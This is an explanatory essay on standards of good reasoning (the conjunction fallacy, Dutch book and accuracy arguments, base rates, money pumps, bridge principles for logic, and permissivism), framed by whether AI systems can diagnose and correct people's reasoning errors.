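# Can AI Identify and Correct Human Reasoning Errors, and What Sets the Standard of Good Reasoning?

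## What it means to call reasoning mistaken

A reasoning error is a breach of a standard of good thinking, such as a rule of logic or of probability theory. Psychologists have looked for such errors in the laboratory since the 1960s and have reported many. Researchers still dispute how many of those reports are sound, because they disagree about the standards and about how participants understood their tasks. Anyone who wants an AI system to find and correct mistakes in human reasoning has to take a position in that dispute.

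The question has become practical because, in late 2026, AI outperforms experts in parts of mathematics and more than a billion people use it. People will often be unable to check an AI's criticism of their reasoning, and an AI that is good at proving theorems isn't necessarily good at working out what they meant.

### The Linda problem

The most famous alleged error concerns a fictional woman. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements was more probable:

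- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Of these students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Their answer conflicts with the conjunction rule of probability theory, which holds for any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A and B can't be more probable than A alone, because every situation in which both are true is one in which A is true. If 100 women fit Linda's description, the feminist bank tellers among them can't outnumber the bank tellers. This rule holds whatever probabilities a person starts from, so Tversky and Kahneman needed no facts about Linda to conclude that people who ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" were mistaken. They called this error the conjunction fallacy.

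They proposed that people answer the question about probability by judging resemblance, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match. In a longer version of the task, some students ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, while others ranked them by how closely she resembled the typical member of each group. The two sets of average rankings correlated at 0.98. When the researchers removed the personality sketch and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Training made little difference in the eight-statement version, where 89% of students with no background in statistics broke the rule, as did 85% of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school.

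### Was it an error?

One reply is that the students were answering a different question. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, pointed out that "probable" has legitimate everyday meanings, such as "plausible", that have little to do with mathematical probability. The option "bank teller" can also be read as "bank teller and not a feminist" when it appears beside "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Gigerenzer estimated from several studies that 20 to 50% of participants read it this way, and they can then pick the feminist bank teller without breaking any rule of probability.

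Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this objection. They asked 119 new students to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read "not a feminist" into the plain option, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When they reworded the plain option to say that Linda works as a bank teller "whether or not" she is also an active feminist, the share fell to 57%. This suggests that misreading explains part of the result, though some of the fall may have come from resemblance again, since mentioning feminism raised the rating of the plain option.

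Their best evidence against the language reply comes from a bet described without the words "probable" or "and". They told students about a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered them $25 if the sequence they chose turned up on successive rolls. One choice was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, which makes it look more typical of a mostly green die but less likely to turn up. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

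Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, raised a deeper objection to the rule itself. On the frequentist view, which was dominant in statistics departments at the time, probabilities describe how often something happens in a long series of cases. Linda is one woman, so for a strict frequentist the question of how probable it is that she works in a bank has no mathematical answer, and no answer can violate the mathematics. Gigerenzer granted that the students' choice does violate Bayesian theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and applies them to single events. He also predicted that people would do much better when asked about frequencies, as the psychologist Klaus Fiedler had already found in 1988. In two experiments, 91% and 83% of participants broke the rule when they ranked probabilities, compared with 22% and 17% when they estimated how many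 women like Linda would fit each statement.

A bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller pays only if she is a bank teller, so a bet that she is a bank teller pays whenever the first bet does, and perhaps at other times too. A person who wants the money and picks the narrower bet has chosen badly, whether or not single events have probabilities. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 60 students this choice with an imaginary $10 prize, 56% picked the narrower bet. Gigerenzer answered that errors in the dice game also largely disappear when people judge frequencies. That supports his account of how people think, but it doesn't justify the choice the players made.

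The philosophical analysis *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* concludes that Gigerenzer criticised researchers for assuming, without argument, that there are standards for judgements about single cases and that they knew what those standards require. Kahneman and Tversky had earlier taken him to make the stronger claim that no standard governs such judgements.

A third reply accepts that the answer was wrong but disputes what it shows about the person. Resemblance is often a good guide to what is likely. Samuels and Stich (2004), in *Rationality and Psychology*, quote Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 remark that in many situations representative outcomes are in fact more likely. On this view, the person applied a useful habit to a question designed to make it fail. Tversky and Kahneman would not have objected much. They compared their problems to visual illusions, which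 reveal how normal sight works without implying that people see badly, and they said that their results give no unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. Gigerenzer took the idea further with what he calls ecological rationality, the view that a way of thinking is good or bad relative to the environment in which someone uses it.

### Kahneman's reply and the joint experiments

Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in 1996. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) recounts their argument that frequency questions help mainly because they make the correct rule easy to spot when people see both options together. To test this, they asked one group of students to estimate how many women like Linda were bank tellers, and a separate group to estimate how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The estimates for feminist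 bank tellers were higher on average, even though both groups were thinking about frequencies.

Ralph Hertwig, a collaborator of Gigerenzer's, suspected that the word "and" explained people's answers to the Linda problem. "We invited friends and colleagues to the party" describes everyone in either group, and a student who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way would be right to give a higher number for it than for "bank tellers". In an experiment in Munich, Hertwig's participants estimated that of 1,000 women like Linda, 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". When the phrase was "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the estimate dropped to 125.

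Hertwig and Kahneman designed three experiments together instead of exchanging further critiques, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They called this an adversarial collaboration. The crucial phrase was "bank tellers and are feminists", which cannot easily mean "everyone in either group". Hertwig predicted that it would eliminate the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Each participant judged only one of the phrases below. The experiments differed in how many unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers, participants also judged.

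| Average estimate, out of 100 women like Linda | One filler | No filler | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

With one filler, Kahneman was right, and the effect appeared even with the "who are" wording, which both men had expected to remove it. With no filler, Hertwig was right, because the effect appeared only with the ambiguous "and". With five fillers, it appeared with both phrases tested. Nobody had predicted this pattern. A parallel story about James, a bohemian dropout who might be an artist or a Republican, produced no effect in the first experiment and a clear one in the third.

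Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted the results differently. Kahneman held that comparing categories leads people to picture a typical feminist bank teller, while judging one phrase alone makes them attend to its wording. He admitted that he thought of this only after seeing the data. Hertwig noticed that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for plain bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but left the estimate for "and are" almost unchanged, so an experimenter may be able to produce or eliminate the effect by choosing the fillers. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity is only one of several causes, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override the heuristic.

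In 2021 Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study. They found the effect for Linda, no effect for James, and no support for the idea that ambiguous wording was responsible. A catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed, under FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

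In the joint experiments, no participant saw both the plain category and the conjunction, so none contradicted themselves. The inconsistency is between the averages of different groups. Hertwig regarded such designs as treacherous for this reason. Tversky and Kahneman had defended them, arguing that people seldom meet the two options side by side in life, and that a doctor or a judge usually weighs one vivid scenario alone. Both points seem right. The experiments provide some evidence about how judgements form, but they give anyone hoping to correct individuals very little evidence about whether a particular student made a mistake. Even in the original version, where each student saw both options, the 85% must include some who broke the rule and some who read the question another way, and their answers alone do not show which students did which.

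### What a corrector needs

To tell one of the original 142 students that she has reasoned badly, a person or machine needs a standard that applies to her and a correct understanding of her task, information and goals. The correction also needs to leave her better off. Most of the Linda dispute comes from researchers who were confident about one of these requirements and careless about another.

A standard of reasoning is normative, meaning that it concerns how people ought to reason. A descriptive account covers how they do reason, and the representativeness heuristic is part of one such account. A prescriptive account offers advice that helps real people get closer to the standard, such as "count cases instead of judging likelihoods". Evidence of one kind does not settle a question of another. Tversky and Kahneman stated explicitly that widespread violations do not weaken the authority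 of the rules of probability, although they make those rules poor descriptions of behaviour and harder to turn into advice. Samuels and Stich note that researchers in this field seldom argue for their standard. Most tacitly adopt what the philosopher Edward Stein called the Standard Picture, on which people ought to reason by principles derived from logic, probability theory and the like.

The conjunction rule is a standard of coherence, which is how well a person's beliefs fit with one another. Accuracy is how well beliefs fit the facts, and a person can easily have one without the other. Suppose Linda is a schoolteacher. Someone who gave a 90% chance that she was a bank teller and an 80% chance that she was a feminist bank teller was coherent but badly wrong. Giving the first a 2% chance and the second 3% would be incoherent, though close to the truth. Tversky and Kahneman explained that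 theorists made consistency the test of rationality because, while a ruler can check a judgement of distance, there is often no instrument that measures the probability of a single event. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and held that consistency is the only test. In a passage that Gigerenzer quotes, he wrote of a person's probability for an event that "no experience can prove him right, or wrong".

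Similarly, whether a belief is true doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was good. A traveller reads the official timetable and expects the 9:15 train, which the company cancelled a minute ago without notice. Her reasoning is fine, even though her belief is false. A gambler who has watched red win five times at roulette decides that black is due, bets on it and wins. He reasoned badly but happened to be right about the next spin. A corrector that looks only at outcomes will misjudge the reasoning in both cases.

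Tversky and Kahneman proposed a still useful test of whether a person has made a reasoning error or misunderstood the question. They called an answer a "fallacy" only if most of the people who gave it would accept, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real error, that it was conceptual and not verbal, and that they should have known the right answer or how to find it. Someone who misunderstood the question will say so instead. The researchers tried this with physicians who had ranked the symptoms a patient was likely to have, often placing a pair of symptoms above one member of the pair. When asked how they had understood the question, 60 of 62 chose the reading on which the conjunction rule applies. In a separate discussion with 24 physicians, most seemed surprised and dismayed by their mistake, and none defended it. However, a persuasive enough explanation might lead people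 to accept a wrong diagnosis of their reasoning, and this risk grows with the skill of the corrector.

A genuine error can be a failure of competence, meaning that the person lacks the skill, or of performance, meaning that they have the skill but failed to use it correctly on that occasion. A child who has never learned to carry lacks the competence to add a column of numbers, while a tired accountant who adds it wrongly has made a performance error. In *Rethinking Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet (2012) describe a pessimistic interpretation of the experiments, according to which ordinary people lack the competence for a wide range of reasoning tasks and rely on simple heuristics instead. The Linda results fall somewhere in between. Students generally endorsed the conjunction rule in the abstract, and most noticed that one option contained the other, but the untrained students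 did not see that this settled the question. One of them conceded that the rule was valid but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

The difference affects what kind of correction will work. A reminder is enough for a slip. Argument alone did poorly on the Linda problem. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students a correct argument based on the conjunction rule and a faulty one based on resemblance, 65% found the faulty one more convincing. Rewording did far better on another problem, about a health survey. When students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55, 65% gave the combination the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, and the share fell to 11% among students who also first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

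However, answering a reworded question better does not necessarily mean that someone reasons better. Statistical training did help somewhat. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% broke the rule when they rated the two statements about Linda directly, compared with 82% of untrained students. But when separate groups judged the bank teller and the feminist bank teller, highly trained students produced the same pattern as everyone else. Their training had taught them to recognize the rule when they saw both statements together, but had not reduced their tendency to judge by resemblance.

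## Logic, probability and expected utility as standards

The conjunction rule, which most students broke in the Linda problem, is one small consequence of probability theory. Researchers who judge human reasoning mostly take their standards from probability theory, logic and expected utility theory. Each of them rules out certain combinations of attitudes:

- Logic rules out beliefs that can't all be true together, such as the beliefs that every shop is shut, that the bakery is a shop and that the bakery is open.
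- Probability theory rules out degrees of confidence that don't fit together, such as 60% confidence that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confidence that it won't.
- Expected utility theory rules out preferences that don't fit together, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

The theories overlap. Hahn (2026) points out in *Human Rationality in Research* that errors in logic also violate probability theory, and that probability is part of decision theory. For example, someone who is certain that every shop is shut and that the bakery is a shop is incoherent unless they are also certain that the bakery is shut.

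All three are standards of coherence, which doesn't guarantee accuracy, so their defenders need to explain what is bad about breaking them.

### The Dutch book

Probability theory has three axioms. No probability is below zero. A statement that has to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't", has probability 1, or 100%. If two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. The probabilities of rain and no rain must therefore add up to 100%, so a person who gives 60% to each violates the axioms.

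Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't. The best-known argument that she has made a mistake uses bets. If her confidence determines how much she will bet, she will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| She pays for both tickets | −$1.20 | −$1.20 |
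| Rain ticket | +$1.00 | $0 |
| No-rain ticket | $0 | +$1.00 |
| Result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

She loses $0.20 whatever happens, and the bookmaker who sold her the tickets doesn't need to know anything about the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and de Finetti developed it.

If someone's betting prices violate the axioms, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. Someone who thinks Linda is 2% likely to be a bank teller and 3% likely to be a feminist bank teller would sell a $1 ticket on the first for $0.02 and buy one on the second for $0.03, and would lose at least a cent. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if a person's betting prices obey the axioms. The argument needs this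 result because obeying the axioms would be poor advice if it didn't prevent such losses.

One objection is that she can refuse to bet. Another is that the bookmaker might instead buy both tickets from her at $0.60 each, in which case she collects $1.20, pays out $1 and is certain to profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes how the philosopher Alan Hájek used such cases to build a "Czech book" argument that people ought to violate the axioms. Hájek also showed that this argument fails if people accept bets that look better than fair as well as bets that look exactly fair, because a coherent person will then also sell both tickets at $0.60 and make the same profit. Under that assumption, incoherence offers no sure gain that a coherent person can't also get, but it still brings the risk of a sure loss.

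The argument also assumes that someone who would accept each bet separately would accept them together. In the same encyclopedia entry's example, a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to make both, because he could lose his bus fare. Theorists can avoid this problem by using very small stakes or by measuring the bets in utility instead of dollars, but both changes make the bets less like those real people face.

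Even if she had to bet, it's unclear why losing money would show a fault in her beliefs. The philosophers Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected in 1979 that the loss has no bearing on whether the beliefs are true. If a millionaire paid people to be 60% confident of both rain and no rain, they would have a reason to want those opinions but would have learned nothing about the weather.

Ramsey's remarks suggest a reply, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms later developed. On this reading, the loss only illustrates an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. The two tickets together pay exactly $1 in any weather, so they are worth $1, yet she values them separately at a total of $1.20. This is a better argument, but it shows only that something is wrong with how she values bets. A further argument is needed to show that something is wrong with her opinions about the weather.

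### Accuracy instead of money

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, tried to supply that argument by replacing money with accuracy. A degree of confidence is more accurate the closer it is to 100% for a truth and to 0% for a falsehood. One way to measure the distance is the Brier score, which a meteorologist proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. For each statement, take the difference between the person's confidence and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), and square it. Adding up the squares gives a penalty, so lower is better. If it rains, the person who gave 60% to both rain and no rain gets

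(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

| Confidence in rain / no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

She would have been more accurate at 50/50 whatever happened, and she could have worked this out in advance without any evidence about the weather. Joyce proved that for any set of opinions that violates the axioms, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible situation. People who want accurate opinions therefore have a reason to be coherent even if they never gamble.

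The result depends on how we measure accuracy. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and truth, without squaring, the 60/60 forecaster would get a penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whatever the weather. The 50/50 forecaster would also get 1, and no other pair of opinions would do better in both cases, so the argument against the 60/60 forecaster would fail.

To justify rejecting the plain measure, Joyce offered six axioms that he thought any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should satisfy. One axiom requires a compromise halfway between two equally inaccurate sets of opinions to be more accurate than either. The plain measure breaks this axiom because 55/55 also gets a penalty of 1. Patrick Maher replied in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the six axioms are implausible and that Joyce's argument fails without them.

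Later versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reviews, rely on a different condition called strict propriety, which requires that anyone with coherent opinions expect them to score better than any others. The plain measure fails this condition. Someone who is 60% confident of rain expects a penalty of 0.48 on that statement if she stays at 60%, but only 0.40 if she becomes certain. A measure that rewards her for claiming certainty on such weak evidence seems a poor measure of accuracy. If the measure is strictly proper, and small changes in confidence make only small changes in the score, the theorem shows that for every incoherent set of opinions, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are. No set of opinions beats a coherent set in this way.

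A sceptic can object that strict propriety favours coherent opinions from the start, since it protects only them. Joyce defended the condition in 2009 by arguing that any coherent set of opinions could be the only reasonable response to some body of evidence, but Hájek disputed this defence. Alexander Pruss argues that someone who can act on incoherent opinions without falling for Dutch books also has plausible replies to the accuracy arguments. Still, the accuracy argument answers Kennedy and Chihara better than the betting argument does, because it identifies a harm to the beliefs as beliefs.

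### The taxicab problem

The axioms also govern how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of an answer. Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people follow this rule with a problem about a cab involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says that the cab in the accident was blue. The court tests the witness in similar conditions and finds that she identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

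The most common answer is 80%. To get the textbook answer, imagine 100 accidents of this kind, of which 15 involve blue cabs. The witness correctly calls 12 of those 15 cabs blue. She also mistakes 17 of the 85 green cabs for blue ones. She therefore says "blue" 29 times and is right 12 times, which is about 41%. Bayes' rule does the same calculation with probabilities:

P(blue | she says blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

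The 15% is the prior, the probability before the evidence comes in. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people give such background figures too little weight. Here, people seem to confuse the 80% chance that the witness says "blue" if the cab was blue with the chance that the cab was blue if she says "blue".

However, 15% is the share of blue cabs in the city, and the calculation needs the probability that a blue cab was in this accident. The two can differ. The blue company might run most of the night shifts, or work mainly in that neighbourhood, or hire reckless drivers. The answer changes a great deal with the prior:

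| Probability of a blue cab before the testimony | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 15% | 41% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% |

Someone who thinks both companies were equally likely to have been involved should therefore answer 80%, the answer the textbook calls a fallacy. Bayes' rule determines how much the testimony should change her initial estimate, but not what that estimate should be. The 41% figure is correct only if we also assume that the accident was like a random draw from the city's cabs.

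Kahneman and Tversky also tried a version in which the 85% and 15% were shares of accidents instead of shares of cabs. People then gave these figures considerable weight, although their typical answer was still above 41%. Part of the original result may therefore come from people reasonably doubting that the size of a fleet matters, and part from a failure to combine the base rate with the testimony. An answer of 80% fits both explanations, but a follow-up question might separate them. If only 1% of accidents involved blue cabs, the testimony would raise the probability to only about 4%, and an answer of 80% would be hard to justify.

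### Preferences and the money pump

Expected utility theory extends the standard from beliefs to choices. A person's utility for an outcome is a number that represents how much she wants it. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome) × U(outcome)

Suppose the chance of rain is 40%, and a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk without it, 0 to a soaking, and 7 to carrying it in any weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is less than 7, so she should take it. Someone who hates carrying things might assign only 5 to carrying it, and should leave it at home. Expected utility theory doesn't criticize either preference.

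People don't have such numbers in their heads, so it may seem odd to require them to maximize the total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that they don't need to think about numbers at all. Anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms will choose as if she were maximizing expected utility on some scale. The argument then turns on whether a reasonable person has to satisfy the axioms. Two of them have caused most of the debate:

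- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives her A with some probability and C otherwise to a gamble that gives her B with the same probability and C otherwise.

The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump, which is closely related to the Dutch book. Suppose the person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has a cup of tea. She would pay a cent to exchange it for juice, another cent to exchange the juice for coffee, and a third to exchange the coffee for tea. She then has tea again but is three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat the process as long as she keeps trading.

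In reality she would notice. A person who can see where the trades are heading can simply decline the first one, so it's not obvious that her preferences will cost her anything. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this in 2020 with a pump that works on people who look ahead. The trader makes three offers in turn:

1. She can pay a cent for tea now, or wait.
2. If she waits, she can have coffee for free, or wait again.
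3. If she waits again, she can have either juice or tea for free.

She reasons backwards. At the last step she would choose juice, since she prefers it to tea. The second step is therefore a choice between coffee and juice, and she would take the coffee. So at the first step she can either end up with coffee or pay a cent for tea, and she likes tea enough to pay. Her foresight has led her to buy tea that she could have had for nothing by waiting twice.

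She can escape this trap too, by deciding at the start to wait for the free tea and sticking to that plan, even though she will prefer juice when the moment comes. Whether it is rational to stick to such a plan is disputed. The money pump does show that circular preferences can't guide her through a series of choices if she takes whichever available option she prefers at each step. It is weaker as a proof that anyone with circular preferences will lose out.

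The case for independence is more abstract. Suppose the same coin toss decides both gambles. If it lands heads, she gets C whichever gamble she picked, so C gives her no reason to favour either. If it lands tails, she gets A or B, depending on her choice, and she prefers A. So it seems she should pick the gamble that includes A.

The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either one. Most people would say that the mother is being fair. Defenders of the axiom reply that "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the treat because her mother chose her", so the mother doesn't violate it. That seems right in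 this case, but if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever someone appears to violate the axiom, no behaviour will ever count as violating it. The same difficulty arises with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate independence.

### Does logic tell anyone what to believe?

Logic looks like the safest of the three standards. Anything that follows from true beliefs is also true, and at least one belief in any inconsistent set is false. These facts seem to support two rules for reasoning: people should believe whatever their beliefs imply, and they should never hold inconsistent beliefs.

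Gilbert Harman (1984) argued that this confuses logic with reasoning. Logic concerns which statements follow from which, while reasoning is a procedure for changing one's mind, and it involves giving up old beliefs as well as adding new ones. Consider a woman who believes that today is Monday, and that if today is Monday, the museum is open. These beliefs imply that the museum is open, but she arrives to find the doors locked and the lights off. It would be absurd for her to conclude that it is open. She should give up one of her two beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which. In general, someone who believes p and "if p then q" may respond by accepting q, by dropping p or by dropping the conditional.

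The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* collects further problems for the rule that people should believe whatever their beliefs imply. Every belief implies infinitely many others, most of them useless. For example, a man who believes he is wearing blue socks would also have to believe that he is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly. Some consequences are also too hard for anyone to derive. The axioms of arithmetic may imply a statement whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. The philosopher John Broome added that every belief implies itself, so the rule would require people to keep every belief they already have, however carelessly they formed it.

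The rule against inconsistency has its own counterexample, the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. A careful historian writes a book containing 300 claims, each of which she has checked and believes. She also knows that every book of this kind has turned out to contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. Her beliefs are inconsistent, since the 300 claims and the preface statement can't all be true. Yet she seems more reasonable than an author who claims to have made no mistakes.

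If each claim has a 99% chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She should therefore be very confident of each claim and also very confident that at least one is false. These degrees of confidence are coherent, and inconsistency appears only if she simply believes everything she is very confident of.

People need plain beliefs as well as degrees of confidence, and books consist of plain statements, which counts against the response that only degrees of confidence matter. A related argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on epistemic utility gives the historian some support, because it implies that inconsistency is sometimes worth accepting if the aim is accuracy. Suppose that each true belief adds some value and each false belief subtracts some. With enough claims, a person who believes all of them can expect to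 do better than one who suspends judgement, even if she knows that the whole set is inconsistent.

It would be strange if logic had no bearing at all on what people ought to believe. The philosopher John MacFarlane proposed to look for what he called bridge principles, which connect facts about what follows from what to duties about belief. They have the general form: if these premises imply this conclusion, then a person's attitudes to them ought to be such and such. MacFarlane varied three features of the duty:

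- Its strength. The person may have an obligation, a permission or only a reason that other reasons can outweigh.
- Its content. It may concern believing the conclusion, or only not disbelieving it.
- Its scope. A narrow obligation applies once she believes the premises, and tells her to believe the conclusion. A wide obligation applies to the combination, so she can satisfy it either by believing the conclusion or by giving up a premise. In a further version, if she ought to believe the premises, then she ought to believe the conclusion.

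These choices give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles, and there are more if we include versions that cover only implications the person knows about. Different choices deal with different objections. Wide scope solves the museum case, because the woman can drop a premise. A duty not to disbelieve the conclusion avoids the clutter of useless beliefs, and a restriction to known implications removes the demand to find impossibly long proofs. The preface paradox is the hardest case, because the historian knows what her claims imply and disbelieves it anyway. A principle can accommodate her if it gives her only a reason not to disbelieve it, and her knowledge of past errors outweighs that reason.

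A principle that survives every objection may be too weak to be very useful. If logic gives people only a reason that other considerations can override, an inconsistency counts against someone's reasoning but doesn't by itself show that the reasoning is bad. Philosophers also haven't agreed on a principle. Steinberger (2017), in *Consequence and normative guidance*, set out criteria for judging the candidates. Orilia (2022), in *A new bridge principle for the normativity of logic*, rejected both those criteria and Steinberger's proposed principle, and offered another.

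### What coherence leaves open

Coherence arguments can show that something has to change without showing what. The museum visitor must give up a belief, and the tea drinker must give up a preference, but neither argument shows which one. The same is true of the forecaster who gave 60% to both rain and no rain. The accuracy argument favours 50/50, or something very close to it, because only those opinions score better than hers whether or not it rains. But suppose she settled on 60% for rain after studying the weather charts carefully, and gave 60% to "no rain" through carelessness. The sensible correction is then 60/40, even though it would score worse than her original opinions if the day stayed dry. A corrector needs to know how the opinions were formed to choose the right repair.

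Coherence also doesn't determine what probabilities people should start with. Two jurors hear the witness in the taxicab case. One begins with a 15% probability that the cab was blue and ends at 41%, while the other begins at 50% and ends at 80%. Neither has violated the probability axioms. More evidence would bring their estimates closer together. If three independent witnesses, each 80% reliable, all said "blue", the jurors would reach about 92% and 98%. But people often have to decide before they have that much evidence, and for some questions it never becomes available.

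Philosophers disagree about whether both jurors could be reasonable if they had the same evidence. According to the uniqueness thesis, any body of evidence supports just one opinion on a question, so at least one juror has misjudged the evidence. Permissivists deny this and hold that at least some bodies of evidence allow more than one reasonable opinion.

The philosopher Roger White defends uniqueness by arguing that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence allowed a juror to believe either that the cab was blue or that it was green, she could apparently do just as well by tossing a coin and believing the result. Permissivists can reply that people don't choose their beliefs this way. Each juror reasons from her own starting point and her own sense of what counts as a good explanation, and she can't abandon these at will. Permissivists can also ask their opponents which prior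 is uniquely correct. There is a convincing answer for a random draw from a known set of cabs, but nobody has produced one for most questions in history, politics or ordinary life.

In 2014 Thomas Kelly added an argument that even a believer in uniqueness may have to accept in part. Suppose 65% is the only level of confidence that the evidence for a claim supports. Whether a person should believe the claim outright then depends on how much she values being right compared with avoiding error. If she considers a false belief 1.5 times as bad as a true belief is good, she should believe claims above 60% confidence, including this one. If she considers it twice as bad, the threshold rises to about 67%, and she should suspend judgement. Two people with the same evidence and the same degree of confidence can therefore differ about what to believe, as long as both attitudes to error are rational.

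The dispute affects how much a corrector can criticize. If uniqueness is true, a corrector with the same evidence as the second juror could in principle tell her that 80% is too high, even though her opinions are coherent. If permissivism is true, it would first have to show that her prior lies outside the range the evidence allows.

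## What gives a standard of reasoning its authority

The arguments for coherence all start from judgements that people find convincing. The Dutch book argument relies on the judgement that accepting a certain loss is foolish, and Joyce's argument relies on judgements about what counts as accurate. When a mother who tossed a coin between her children seemed to violate the independence axiom, the axiom's defenders redescribed her choice instead of calling her irrational, letting a judgement about one case limit what the rule could require. But if the rules depend on people's judgements, it's unclear how they can have the authority to show that people's judgements are wrong.

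### Making rules and cases agree

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known answer in 1955. He argued that people defend a particular inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and defend a rule by showing that it leads to inferences they accept. "A rule is amended if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept," Goodman wrote, and people reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. He admitted that this is circular but thought the circularity harmless, because agreement between rules and accepted inferences is all the justification either needs. In 1971 John Rawls applied the same method to ethics and called the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

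When a rule of reasoning conflicts with a judgment about a particular case, people can revise either one. Philosophers dropped the rule that people should believe whatever their beliefs imply because of cases like the visitor whose beliefs imply that the museum is open, but who finds it locked. A student who takes back her answer about Linda because she accepts the conjunction rule revises her judgment instead.

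### Cohen's argument that competence can't be irrational

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used a version of Goodman's account to argue that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out the argument, which has five steps:

1. The evidence for a theory of how people ought to reason comes from intuitions, which are people's immediate and untaught inclinations to judge that a particular inference is right or wrong.
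2. The theory is the simplest set of rules that fits most of these intuitions. It can ignore scattered exceptions, as the ideal gas laws ignore the small deviations of real gases.
3. Psychologists who want to describe people's competence, their underlying ability to reason, have to use the same intuitions and simplify them in the same way.
4. The two theories therefore contain the same rules.
5. So the competence of normal people always matches the correct norms, and any mistakes they make are errors of performance, which come from such things as inattention or limited memory.

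Cohen modeled his view on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Native speakers of English sometimes say ungrammatical things when they are tired or distracted, but nobody concludes that they don't know English, because their competence determines what counts as grammatical in their dialect. Cohen thought that if psychologists discovered people with a different reasoning competence, those people's intuitions would be new evidence about the norms, and theorists would have to revise the norms.

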